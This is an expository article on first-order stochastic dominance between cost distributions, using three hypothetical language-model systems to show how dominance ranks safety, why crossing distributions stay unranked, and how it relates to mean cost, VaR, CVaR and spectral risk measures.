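# First-order stochastic dominance between cost distributions, and why it leaves some pairs unranked

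## Cost distributions and the test for dominance

First-order stochastic dominance is a relation between two probability distributions of the same quantity, such as income, waiting time or harm. One distribution dominates the other if, for every level, it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding that level. Statisticians were using the relation by the 1940s, and economists adopted it in the 1960s to compare gambles. When the relation is used to judge safety, a new system counts as safer than an old one only if, at every level of severity, it is no more likely to cause harm above that level.

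The main alternative to the dominance test is a much simpler test that compares average harm. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model toward responses that people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF raises a helpfulness score while keeping the expected, or average, cost of the responses under a cap. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cap limits only the average and guarantees nothing about rare, severe failures, such as a leak of private data. The paper proposes making the trained model's costs "stochastically smaller" than a reference model's, which is the dominance criterion stated in terms of the safer model.

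### A running example

A *cost* is a number that measures how harmful one outcome is; higher is worse. For a language model, the outcome is a response to a prompt. In Safe RLHF, the number comes from a cost model, a separate network that developers train on preferences about harmfulness. The example here uses a cruder scale with four grades: 0 for a harmless response, 1 for a minor lapse, 10 for serious harm and 50 for the worst outcome on the scale.

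The *cost distribution* of a system gives the probability of each possible cost when the system runs on a stated mix of inputs. Chittepu and colleagues construct it by drawing a prompt at random from the mix, drawing a response from the model, and recording the cost. The randomness comes from both the choice of prompt and the model's sampling.

Take three systems. R is the *reference*, the system already in use, and A and B are candidates to replace it.

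| Responses per 1,000 with cost | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 900 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0.570 |
| System A | 940 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 0.315 |
| System B | 970 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 0.485 |

(The counts stand for exact probabilities. Real evaluators have only a sample, which brings in questions of statistics that have nothing to do with the definition.)

The mean weights each cost by its probability. For R that is (70 × 1 + 25 × 10 + 5 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.57. Both candidates have lower means, so a rule that accepts any system with a mean no higher than R's accepts both. But B produces 8 responses at cost 50, the worst outcome, per 1,000, where R produces 5. B's mean is still lower because it produces 55 fewer responses at cost 1 and 18 fewer at cost 10. Those reductions save 235 units of cost, while the three extra responses at cost 50 add only 150.

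Whether that trade is fair depends on how much worse a 50 is than a 10, and the mean assumes that the scale measures this difference correctly. Anyone who doubts the scale needs to look at the whole distribution, which can be written in three standard ways.

The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), written F(t), is the probability that the cost is at most t. For R, it is 0.900 at t = 0, 0.970 at t = 1, 0.995 at t = 10 and 1 at t = 50. It is constant between the grades. For example, F(7) is also 0.970 because no response has a cost between 1 and 7, excluding 1 itself.

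The *exceedance curve* is 1 − F(t), the probability that the cost is above t. Statisticians also call it the survival function. It carries the same information as the CDF but is usually easier to read for safety work, because it shows directly how often costs exceed a given level. If costs are never negative, the mean is the area under this curve. R's curve has height 0.100 from 0 to 1, 0.030 from 1 to 10, 0.005 from 10 to 50, and 0 from 50 onward, so its mean is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.57. The same sum for B is 0.03 + 0.135 + 0.32 = 0.485. The last rectangle contributes more than half of B's mean and about a third of R's.

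The *quantile function*, written Q(q), reverses the direction of F: it takes a probability q and returns the smallest cost t for which F(t) is at least q. If the 1,000 costs are sorted from lowest to highest, Q(0.95) is the 950th. For R, the 950th cost is 1, the 990th is 10 and the 999th is 50.

### Two forms of the definition

A's cost distribution is *stochastically smaller* than R's if

F_A(t) ≥ F_R(t) for every cost t.

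Subtracting both sides from 1 turns this into a statement about exceedance: A's exceedance curve is nowhere above R's. The distribution with the higher exceedance curve *dominates*, so here R's distribution dominates A's. The other form of the definition uses quantiles:

Q_A(q) ≤ Q_R(q) for every level q strictly between 0 and 1.

In words, the cost at any rank in A's sorted list is no higher than the cost at the same rank in R's. *Relaxation of Stochastic Dominance Constraints via Optimal Mass Transport* (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025) gives both forms in a single definition and states that they are equivalent. They are, but the easy argument for this fails on the distributions that evaluators tend to have.

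If a CDF is continuous and strictly increasing, the quantile function is its inverse, and its graph is the CDF's graph with the axes swapped. A CDF that lies higher therefore reaches each probability level at a lower cost. This argument doesn't cover R or any other system with graded outcomes, because their CDFs have no ordinary inverse. R's CDF jumps from 0.900 to 0.970 at cost 1, so no t satisfies F(t) = 0.95. It then stays at 0.970 until just short of cost 10, so infinitely many t satisfy F(t) = 0.970.

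Wacker (2023), in *Please, not another note about Generalized Inverses*, works out what survives in such cases. (The title is a joke about how many such notes there are; several of the earlier ones contain errors.) Each jump in the CDF becomes a flat stretch of the quantile function, and each flat stretch of the CDF becomes a jump. R's jump at cost 1 turns into a stretch from level 0.900 to level 0.970 on which Q equals 1. For the equivalence, a single lemma of Wacker's is enough:

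q ≤ F(t) if and only if Q(q) ≤ t.

One direction follows from the definition of Q(q) as the smallest cost at which F is at least q. If F(t) is at least q, then t is one such cost, so Q(q) ≤ t.

For the other direction, suppose Q(q) ≤ t. Any cost t′ above t is then also above Q(q), so F(t′) ≥ q because a CDF never falls. A CDF is also continuous from the right, meaning that F(t′) approaches F(t) as t′ decreases to t, so F(t) ≥ q. F is right-continuous because it is defined as the probability of a cost of "at most" t, which includes any jump at t. If F were defined with "less than" instead, the lemma would be false. For example, R's probability of a cost less than 1 is 0.900, which is below 0.95 even though Q(0.95) = 1.

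The two forms now follow from each other. Assume F_A(t) ≥ F_R(t) for every t. For any level q, let t = Q_R(q). Then Q_R(q) ≤ t, so the lemma gives q ≤ F_R(t). Since F_A(t) is at least as large, q ≤ F_A(t). Applying the lemma to A gives Q_A(q) ≤ t = Q_R(q).

Conversely, assume Q_A(q) ≤ Q_R(q) for every q. Pick any cost t, and take any level q with q ≤ F_R(t). By the lemma Q_R(q) ≤ t, hence Q_A(q) ≤ t, hence q ≤ F_A(t). So every level that F_R(t) reaches, F_A(t) reaches too, and F_A(t) ≥ F_R(t). (If F_R(t) is 0 there are no levels to check and nothing to prove.)

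The argument does not require smooth CDFs, so it applies to four coarse grades, a continuous harm score, or a mixture in which most responses score exactly zero and the rest are spread out.

### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the mix of inputs, and run both systems on it.
2. Fix the cost scale, and grade both systems' outcomes on it.
3. At every cost t on the scale, write down each system's exceedance, 1 − F(t).
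4. Compare the two figures at each threshold.
5. Report one of four verdicts on the new system: *smaller* if its figure is nowhere higher and somewhere lower, *larger* if it is nowhere lower and somewhere higher, *equal* if the figures agree everywhere, and *incomparable* if it is higher at one threshold and lower at another.

For the running example the table is short:

| Responses per 1,000 with cost above | 0 | 1 | 10 | Verdict against R |
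|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 100 | 30 | 5 | |
| System A | 60 | 15 | 3 | smaller |
| System B | 30 | 15 | 8 | incomparable |

A has fewer responses than R above every threshold, so A is stochastically smaller and passes the test. B has fewer responses than A or R above 0, and far fewer than R above 1, but above 10 it has 8 responses to R's 5. That single reversal means their CDFs cross, so B and R are incomparable.

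Three thresholds are enough because both exceedance curves are flat between grades and no cost exceeds 50. If the costs are continuous scores, the evaluator has to compare the curves at every value that occurs in either set of outcomes, because the curves can cross between a few round-number thresholds.

"Equal" is a separate verdict because the definition of dominance allows ties, as every distribution dominates itself. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) therefore distinguishes this weak relation from a strict one, which also requires a strict inequality at one or more thresholds. "Smaller" and "larger" in step 5 refer to the strict relation in opposite directions. Two distributions that weakly dominate each other are the same distribution. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) lists this property, antisymmetry,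 among those that make dominance a partial order. Another is transitivity, which means that if A is smaller than R and a later system is smaller than A, the later system is also smaller than R. A partial order need not rank every pair, so the test needs a fourth verdict. "Equal" describes only the distributions, so two systems can fail on entirely different prompts and still be equal.

An evaluator who gets either of the first two steps wrong can obtain almost any verdict. Suppose all the harmful responses in the example come from requests for dangerous instructions, which make up a fifth of the mix. Doubling their share to two fifths doubles every exceedance figure, so A's figures become 120, 30 and 6. Anyone who compares these with R's old figures of 100, 30 and 5 will report that A is *larger* than R, although neither system has changed.

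The cost scale can also produce the opposite error. Suppose the evaluator merges the grades 10 and 50 into a single grade, "severe". B then has 30 responses above 0 and 15 above 1, against R's 100 and 30, and the verdict on B changes from incomparable to smaller. B still produces three more disasters per 1,000 than R, but the scale no longer has a threshold that separates them from ordinary serious harm. Because the verdict can depend on how finely the scale divides the worst outcomes, the evaluator should settle this before seeing any results.

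The test uses only the order of the costs, not the exact numbers assigned to the grades. Replacing 50 with 5,000 raises R's mean from 0.57 to 25.32 but leaves every count in the exceedance table unchanged.

The quantile form gives a second way to run the same test, with no thresholds to choose. Sort each system's 1,000 costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. For A against R:

| Rank in the sorted list | Cost under R | Cost under A |
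|---|---|---|
| 1–900 | 0 | 0 |
| 901–940 | 1 | 0 |
| 941–970 | 1 | 1 |
| 971–985 | 10 | 1 |
| 986–995 | 10 | 10 |
| 996–997 | 50 | 10 |
| 998–1,000 | 50 | 50 |

A's cost is never the higher of the two, so the verdict is again "smaller", as the equivalence proof guarantees. In the table, A's cost is lower by 1 unit at 40 ranks, by 9 units at 15 ranks and by 40 units at 2 ranks. These reductions total 255 units per 1,000 responses, which equals the difference between the two means. The costs are the same at the last three ranks, where both systems still produce the worst outcome.

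Sorting preserves the distribution. Wacker derives from the lemma the familiar fact that applying the quantile function to a uniformly random level produces a random draw from the original distribution, so picking a random rank in the sorted list is equivalent to picking a random response. However, sorting discards which prompt produced which cost. R's 980th cost and A's 980th cost will usually come from different prompts, so a lower figure for A at that rank is no evidence that A handled any particular prompt better.

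When the lists have different lengths, the evaluator compares their quantile functions at common levels instead of matching ranks. The exceedance table is generally easier to use in that case.

### Origins, and the direction of "larger"

The vocabulary comes from statistics. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, proposed a test that uses only the relative ranks of two samples and is equivalent to one Wilcoxon published in 1945. They showed that when one CDF lies above the other at every point, the test is consistent, meaning that it is sure to detect the difference given enough data. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several precise definitions of the idea that larger values of a parameter go with larger values of the variable. Mosler and Scarsini (1991), in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*,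 cite Lehmann's paper for what they call "the usual stochastic dominance order", and show that on the real line it can be stated with either CDFs or survival functions.

Economists came to stochastic dominance through the study of choice under uncertainty. Early papers include Quirk and Saposnik (1962), *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, and Hadar and Russell (1969), *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects*. The idea doesn't seem to have a single inventor. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* puts the earliest uses in 1932 and wide adoption only from 1969–1970, while Ogryczak and Ruszczyński trace the approach to majorization theory, a body of mathematics for comparing lists of numbers.

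Most of the literature on stochastic dominance assumes that larger outcomes are better, as they are for the incomes and investment returns that economists study. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński state this assumption explicitly. Under it, "X dominates Y" means that X is preferable. This can mislead anyone who works with costs, because the mathematics is the same but smaller outcomes are better, so Y is preferable.

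In the running example, F_R(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every t, and the same counts can be read either as dollars paid out by 1,000 lottery tickets or as harm.

| | Outcomes are payoffs | Outcomes are costs |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | R dominates A | R dominates A |
| Above 10, per 1,000 | R pays out more than $10 on 5 tickets, A on 3 | R does harm above 10 in 5 responses, A in 3 |
| Sensible choice | R | A |

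Chittepu and colleagues keep the standard definition, so in training they aim for the reference model's cost to dominate the cost of the model being trained, not the reverse.

The alternative is to compare benefits, defined as the negative of costs, so that larger is better again. A's benefit is at or below −10 exactly when its cost is at least 10, which happens in 15 responses per 1,000, against 30 for R. At every other level too, A is no more likely than R to have a benefit that low. The CDF of A's benefit is therefore nowhere above the CDF of R's, and A dominates R in benefits. Dentcheva and Yi use the same change of sign for a related but weaker order, when they turn a constraint on costs into one on outcomes where more is better.

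Either convention works if the writer names the quantity as well as the relation. "A dominates R" is true of benefits but false of costs, so a safety case that doesn't name the quantity is ambiguous. A reader who is unsure can check the exceedance table for costs, where the safer system has the lower exceedance probabilities.

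## Why some pairs of distributions cannot be ranked

In the running example, B and R are incomparable because their CDFs cross. More data would not make them comparable, since the counts already represent exact probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues call the inability to rank such pairs a practical drawback of dominance. How serious the drawback is depends on what it means for a pair to be unranked and how often evaluators should expect this to happen.

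### The order axioms

X ≼ Y means that F_X(t) ≥ F_Y(t) for every cost t, so X is stochastically smaller than Y or the two distributions are equal. This relation is a partial order because it is reflexive (X ≼ X always holds), transitive and antisymmetric, as the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states in a lemma. Each of these properties follows from the corresponding property of ≥ for numbers, applied at each cost separately.

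Ordinary numbers also have a fourth property, completeness: of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. This one doesn't carry over, because the direction of the inequality can change from one cost to the next. X ≼ Y fails exactly when F_X(s) < F_Y(s) at some cost s. Y ≼ X fails exactly when F_X(t) > F_Y(t) at some cost t. Both fail exactly when there is a cost of each kind, which is what it means for the CDFs to cross. (CDFs that merely touch, or coincide over a stretch, do not cross.)

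Incomparable systems are not necessarily about equally safe, as the running example shows. B is incomparable with R, and also with A, because it has fewer responses than A above cost 0 but more above cost 10. If incomparable systems were equally safe, A and R would both be as safe as B, and therefore as safe as each other, but A is smaller than R. A team that treated incomparable systems as equally safe could replace A with B and then B with R, and would end up with a system that is worse than A at every threshold.

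A partial order may also have no best element. Among A, B and R, no system is smaller than both of the others. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies this point to machine learning generally. A model that beats every alternative under dominance may not exist, so a developer can't train for it. The paper proves a weaker guarantee that at least one model is unbeaten by any other if the set of allowed parameters is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the distribution function changes continuously with the parameters. In the example, both A and B are unbeaten, so the guarantee doesn't help choose between them.

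### Agreement under every increasing loss function

The mean cost depends on the numbers evaluators assign to the grades, while dominance depends only on the order of the grades. A theorem connecting mean cost and dominance shows why dominance cannot rank two distributions that cross.

Call a function ℓ an *increasing loss function* if it assigns a loss to every cost and never assigns a lower loss to a higher cost. Flat stretches are allowed. The theorem is:

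X ≼ Y if and only if E[ℓ(X)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y)] for every increasing loss function ℓ for which both expectations exist.

Arnold and colleagues give the equivalent statement for utilities, where larger outcomes are better. In their version, anyone who prefers more to less and maximizes expected utility will choose the dominant prospect, whatever the shape of their utility function.

For the "only if" direction, recall that applying the quantile function to a uniformly random level produces a random draw from the distribution. The expected loss is therefore an average over levels:

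E[ℓ(X)] = ∫₀¹ ℓ(Q_X(q)) dq.

If X ≼ Y, then Q_X(q) ≤ Q_Y(q) at every level q. Since ℓ is increasing, ℓ(Q_X(q)) ≤ ℓ(Q_Y(q)) at every level, and averaging over levels preserves the inequality.

For the "if" direction, fix a cost t and let ℓ_t be the loss function that equals 1 for costs above t and 0 for all others. Its expected value is just the probability of a cost above t. The function is increasing, so by assumption 1 − F_X(t) ≤ 1 − F_Y(t), which is the same as F_X(t) ≥ F_Y(t). The choice of t was arbitrary, so X ≼ Y. (*Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025) formalizes the equivalence for functions of this all-or-nothing type, which avoids the need for a general theory of integration.)

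The theorem still holds if one admits only loss functions under which every increase in cost matters. The function ℓ_t is not one of these, since it treats a minor lapse and a disaster alike whenever both lie above t, but a small addition makes it one. Suppose X's probability of exceeding t is higher than Y's by δ. For non-negative costs, the function ℓ_t(c) + δ·c/(1 + c) is strictly increasing, and X still has the higher expected loss under it, because the added term changes the difference in expected loss by less than δ.

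On a scale with k grades c₁ < c₂ < … < c_k, the expected loss takes a simple form:

E[ℓ(X)] = ℓ(c₁) + Σ (ℓ(c_{j+1}) − ℓ(c_j)) × P(X > c_j), summing over j = 1, …, k − 1.

Choosing a loss function therefore means choosing k − 1 nonnegative gaps as weights on the k − 1 exceedance probabilities. If one system's exceedance probability is no higher than the other's at any threshold, no choice of weights can give it the higher expected loss. If the probabilities cross, so that X's is higher than Y's at one threshold and lower at another, an evaluator can choose an increasing loss function that gives either system the lower expected loss, by putting enough weight on a threshold where that system's probability is lower.

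### The break-even weight

That leaves open whether anyone would hold both of those loss functions in practice. For B and R, it is easy to check. Keep the costs of 0, 1 and 10, and let the cost of the worst outcome be a free number w, which has to be at least 10 to respect the order of the grades. The total costs per 1,000 responses are:

- R: 70 × 1 + 25 × 10 + 5w = 320 + 5w
- B: 15 × 1 + 7 × 10 + 8w = 85 + 8w
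- A: 45 × 1 + 12 × 10 + 3w = 165 + 3w

B has a lower total than R when 3w < 235, or when w is below about 78. B therefore has the lower total on the original scale, where w = 50. At w = 100, R has the lower total, with 820 against 885 for B. The same calculation for A and B gives a break-even weight of 16.

| Cost w of the worst outcome | Systems by mean cost, lowest first |
|---|---|
| 10 to 16 | B, A, R |
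| 16 to about 78 | A, B, R |
| Above about 78 | A, R, B |

A comes before R in every row, as the theorem requires. B appears in every position.

A weight of 78 makes the worst outcome as bad as 78 minor lapses, or nearly eight cases of serious harm. Two careful evaluators could set w at 50 and 100 and so disagree about B without either making an arithmetic mistake. They disagree about how bad the worst outcome is, which the data on B and R don't measure. The break-even weight is still useful because it replaces a vague dispute about which system is safer with a question about the value of w.

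The break-even weight is a single number only because the weights on the other grades stay fixed. B and R break even when 3 × (w − 10) equals 70 times the gap between the harmless and minor weights plus 15 times the gap between the minor and serious weights. If an evaluator gives minor lapses a weight of 0 and keeps serious harm at 10, the break-even weight is 60 instead of 78.

### Families that always cross

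For some kinds of distribution, crossing is guaranteed before anyone looks at the data. One is any pair of different distributions with the same finite mean. The difference between two finite means equals the signed area between the CDFs:

E[Y] − E[X] = ∫ (F_X(t) − F_Y(t)) dt.

If X ≼ Y, the integrand is never negative. If the means are also equal, the integral is zero, and the CDFs must coincide. This is because CDFs are continuous from the right, so a gap at a single cost would extend over a short interval and make the integral positive. The CDFs of two different distributions with equal means therefore always cross.

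Safe RLHF keeps the average cost under a cap. If a developer uses it to train two models and both end up exactly at the cap, both have the same average cost, so either their cost distributions are identical or dominance can't rank them. By the same formula, only the system with the lower mean can be the stochastically smaller one, so an evaluator who has computed both means needs to test just one direction.

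Normal distributions with unequal spreads also always cross. Take system U with costs distributed as N(2, 1), meaning a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and system V with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. (Negative costs are harmless here, since the test uses only the order.) The two CDFs are equal where the cost lies the same number of standard deviations from each mean:

(t − 2)/1 = (t − 0)/2, which gives t = 4.

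V is less likely than U to exceed any given cost below 4, but more likely to exceed any given cost above 4. For example, V exceeds a cost of 6 about 130 times in 100,000, compared with about 3 times in 100,000 for U.

Lowering V's mean moves the crossing but can't remove it. With a mean of −10, V looks far safer than U, but the CDFs still cross at 14. That is 12 standard deviations above each system's mean, and each system exceeds it less than once in 10³² responses. Exact dominance still classifies the pair as incomparable. The same verdict can therefore reflect a real dispute about values, as with B and R, or a difference in a part of the distribution that no one will ever observe.

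### Rescaled happiness surveys

Economists have debated this problem for happiness surveys, which ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of different groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such data will almost never support the comparison without further assumptions. The answers have an order but no units, so any increasing rescaling of happiness represents them equally well. By the theorem above, the averages keep their order under every such rescaling only if one group's distribution dominates the other's.

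In an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016) illustrate the problem with two invented groups. In group 1, 20% are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group 2, the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%. Group 2 has more people at the top and fewer at the bottom, so its distribution dominates on the three reported categories. However, Bond and Lang treat each answer as covering a range of underlying happiness. If that happiness is normally distributed in both groups, the answers imply means of 0.50 and 0.60 and standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.68. Because the standard deviations differ, the underlying distributions cross, here at the 13th percentile. Standard deviations estimated from large samples will almost never be exactly equal, so Bond and Lang expect the problem nearly everywhere.

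They also give an explicit rescaling, e^{ch}, that reverses the order of the averages. If happiness h is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^{ch} is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2). As c grows, the σ² term dominates, and the group with the larger spread has the higher average. The same reversal occurs for the cost distributions U and V. V has the lower mean cost, but under the loss function e^{ct} its expected loss is higher when c exceeds 4/3.

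The reversals in real data are large. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) rank countries by happiness using the World Values Survey of 2010–2014. If happiness is normally distributed, Nigeria ranks fifth. If it is skewed to the right about as strongly as wealth is in the United States, Nigeria is the happiest country, and if it is skewed equally to the left, Nigeria is the least happy. The appendix also revisits the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. One percentage point of unemployment reduces happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation under a normal distribution, but only as much as 1.00 point under a mild right skew. None of the nine well-known findings that Bond and Lang tested holds without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

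One objection is that many of the rescalings are far-fetched. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tried to measure how far-fetched they are by reproducing 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results change sign under some increasing rescaling, and about 25% do so under one that is plausible given how people use such scales. To find out what is plausible, they asked about 1,100 people in Britain and the United States to space out the numbers 0 to 10 on a line. The average response was around 0.17 on an index that runs from 0 for equal spacing to 1 for a scale with a single jump.

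Their method for detecting reversals is closely related to dominance. They show that, however the K answers are labelled, the regression coefficient is a weighted sum of K − 1 coefficients, one for each threshold between neighbouring answers. The weights depend on the gaps between neighbouring labels. If all K − 1 coefficients have the same sign, no increasing rescaling can reverse the result. In a simple comparison of two groups, these coefficients are the differences between the two CDFs, so the condition is exactly first-order dominance.

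Bond and Lang seem right about the logic, and Kaiser and Lepinteur show that the findings are less fragile than the logic alone suggests. Their result is hard to carry over to harm scores, though, because it rests on evidence that people space the numbers on a life-satisfaction scale fairly evenly. Nobody expects the step from a minor lapse to serious harm to equal the step from serious harm to the worst outcome, so an evaluator who wants to exclude some values of w as implausible needs a separate argument.

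### How many thresholds have to agree

A crossing needs at least two thresholds. A scale with only two grades, say "harmless" and "harmful", has one threshold and therefore one exceedance probability per system, so dominance ranks every pair. With three grades, some pairs cannot be ranked. *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* (Fried, 2019) gives the example of probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). The first distribution has a higher probability of being above the lowest grade (2/3 against 1/2) but a lower probability of being in the top grade (1/3 against 1/2), so neither dominates the other.

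A picture helps here. Plot each three-grade distribution as a point in the plane, with its two exceedance probabilities as coordinates, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the reference. Systems to the lower left are stochastically smaller than the reference, and systems to the upper right are larger. Everything in the other two quadrants is incomparable with it. With k grades there are k − 1 coordinates and up to 2^{k−1} such regions around the reference, and only two of these contain comparable systems. That is two regions in eight for the four grades of the running example, and two in 1,024 for an eleven-point scale. (The regions differ in size, so these fractions are not probabilities.)

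Each threshold on its own ranks all systems, possibly with ties, and X ≼ Y holds when all k − 1 rankings agree. Fewer rankings cannot give the same result, however they are chosen, for instance by combining several thresholds into a score.

To see why, start from a distribution in which every grade has positive probability. For each threshold j, let S_j be a system that is slightly worse than this starting point at threshold j only, and let T_j be one that is worse by the same amount at every threshold except j. S_j and T_j are incomparable, so any set of rankings that reproduces dominance must include one that puts T_j strictly ahead of S_j. But no single ranking can do this for two different thresholds i and j. Since S_i is worse only at threshold i, and T_j is equally bad there, S_i ≼ T_j. In the same way S_j ≼ T_i. A ranking that respects dominance and puts T_i ahead of S_i and T_j ahead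 of S_j would then give

S_i at least level with T_j, T_j ahead of S_j, S_j at least level with T_i, and T_i ahead of S_i,

which puts S_i ahead of itself. Every threshold therefore needs its own ranking, and k − 1 is the minimum. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) reports the same number for majorization, which amounts to dominance restricted to distributions whose probabilities never rise from one grade to the next.

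No single risk score can reproduce dominance on a scale with three or more grades, and the number of scores required grows with the number of grades. A continuous cost has infinitely many thresholds. In a related theorem that Arnold and colleagues cite, Brockett and Kahane proved in 1992 that no finite list of inequalities between moments, such as the mean, implies dominance.

### How often random pairs are comparable

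Finer scales have more thresholds, so comparable pairs probably become rare on them. Fried proved that two distributions over k grades, drawn uniformly at random, are comparable with probability 2/k. Fried's proof integrates over the space of distributions, but a shorter one uses the ballot problem, a classic puzzle about the order in which votes are counted.

We can draw a distribution uniformly by placing n = k − 1 points at random on the interval from 0 to 1 and using the lengths of the k pieces as the probabilities of the grades. The points, sorted from left to right, are the values of the CDF at the first n grades. We do this once for X and once for Y, then write down an X or a Y for each of the 2n points, from left to right.

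X ≼ Y means that F_X is at least F_Y at every grade, so the first X comes after the first Y, the second X after the second Y, and so on. The X's therefore never outnumber the Y's during the reading. This is the condition in the ballot problem, where one candidate must never trail during the count.

There are C(2n, n) possible sequences, all equally likely. Each sequence that breaks the condition has a first place where the X's lead by one. Changing every X after that place to a Y, and every Y after it to an X, gives a sequence with n + 1 X's and n − 1 Y's. Every sequence with those totals comes from exactly one sequence that breaks the condition, so C(2n, n + 1) sequences break it. They make up n/(n + 1) of the total, which leaves 1/(n + 1) for the sequences with X ≼ Y. By symmetry, the same fraction has Y ≼ X, so the probability that the pair is comparable is 2/(n + 1) = 2/k.

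With three grades, one can check this by hand. The six sequences are XXYY, XYXY, XYYX, YXXY, YXYX and YYXX. The lead switches between X and Y only in XYYX and YXXY, so four of the six pairs are comparable.

The probability that the two distributions can be ranked is 1/2 on four grades, 1/5 on ten grades, and 1/50 on a hundred grades. These figures don't predict how often real systems can be ranked, because the calculation draws the two distributions uniformly and independently. A uniform draw over four grades puts a quarter of all responses in the worst grade on average, and a new model is usually a modification of an old one, so their distributions are related. If the modification reduces harm of every kind, the pair can be ranked however fine the scale is. The calculation mainly shows how hard the criterion is to meet when nothing shifts the probabilities of exceeding each threshold in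 the same direction.

If two samples of n costs each come from the same continuous distribution, the merged costs again form a random sequence of n X's and n Y's. By the same count, one sample is below the other at every rank with probability 2/(n + 1). For samples of 1,000 that is about 0.2%, so an evaluator who runs the same system twice and scores it on a continuous scale will almost always see the two sets of results cross. A crossing between samples is therefore weak evidence that the underlying distributions cross.

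### A count from neural network comparisons

*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) is the source of an often-quoted figure for how rarely dominance appears in practice. It reanalysed 510 comparisons between neural networks for language tasks such as recognizing names in text. Each comparison used two models' test scores from many training runs with different random seeds and settings. Only 5 of the 510 comparisons (0.98%) showed a significant stochastic order.

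The figure is a rough guide at best. The networks belong to an earlier generation, and the scores measured accuracy over training runs, not harm over responses. More importantly, Dror and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, in this setting to test whether a random score from one model beats a random score from the other more than half the time. Dominance implies this for continuous scores, as they prove in their appendix, but the converse is false. B and R are a counterexample, though their graded costs allow ties. A random response from B has a lower cost than a random response from R about 9.7% of the time and a higher cost about 2.8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Given enough data, the test would find a significant difference in B's favour, although the two are incomparable. A non-significant result doesn't establish a crossing either, since the samples may just be too small.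 The true share of comparable pairs could therefore be higher or lower than 0.98%.

Dror and colleagues compared the same network trained with two optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, over thousands of runs. Adam had the higher mean accuracy, 0.9224 against 0.9190, but the lower median, 0.9319 against 0.9349. Adam's higher mean rules out dominance by RMSProp, and its lower median rules out dominance by Adam. These four numbers are therefore enough to show that the cumulative distributions must cross. Dror and colleagues still wanted to rank such pairs, so they proposed almost stochastic dominance, which allows limited violations of dominance.

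## What a finding of dominance guarantees and what it leaves out

When dominance ranks a pair, as it ranks A and R in the running example, it also settles many other comparisons between them. It implies that A has no higher expected loss than R under any increasing loss function. It also settles comparisons on the quantile-based summaries that risk managers in banking and insurance mostly use.

### Quantile-based risk measures

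The *value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the cost quantile at that level:

VaR_α(X) = Q_X(α).

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of all the quantiles above that level:

CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫_α¹ Q_X(q) dq.

At α = 0.99, VaR is the 99th percentile of cost, and CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1% of outcomes. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) defines both this way for losses, using the common name "expected shortfall" for CVaR.

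A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of all the quantiles:

ρ_φ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(q) Q_X(q) dq,

where the weight φ(q) is never negative, never falls as q rises, and integrates to 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of 1/(1 − α) above level α and 0 below it gives CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues list several gentler choices, including φ(q) = 2q, which increases steadily from the best outcome to the worst. VaR is not a spectral risk measure because it puts all its weight on one level and gives the worse quantiles none.

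For the three systems of the running example, the measures are:

| | Mean | VaR at 0.98 | VaR at 0.995 | CVaR at 0.99 | Spectral risk, φ(q) = 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference R | 0.570 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1.121 |
| System A | 0.315 | 1 | 10 | 22 | 0.624 |
| System B | 0.485 | 1 | 50 | 42 | 0.965 |

A is at or below R in every column. B is below R in three columns and above it in two, so whether B or R looks safer depends on the measure. A and B have the same VaR at 0.98, although B produces the worst outcome more than twice as often, because VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its level are. *Monetary Risk Measures* (Jia, Xia and Zhao, 2020) lists this weakness among the standard criticisms of VaR.

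For VaR, the guarantee is the quantile form of the definition, so A dominates R if and only if A's VaR is no higher than R's at every level. Jia and colleagues state the same equivalence for gains, where VaR is the negative of a low quantile. For spectral risk, the guarantee follows from multiplying both sides of Q_A(q) ≤ Q_R(q) by φ(q) and integrating. This works for any nonnegative φ, so the guarantee also covers weights that concentrate on the middle of the distribution.

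First-order dominance implies a lower CVaR at every level, but the converse does not hold. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) notes that a lower CVaR at every level is equivalent to second-order dominance, a weaker relation. Suppose one system always costs 5 and another costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. The first has a CVaR of 5 at every level, and the second has a CVaR between 5 and 10. But the first always costs more than 3, while the second does so only half the time, so the CDFs cross and neither system has first-order dominance over the other.

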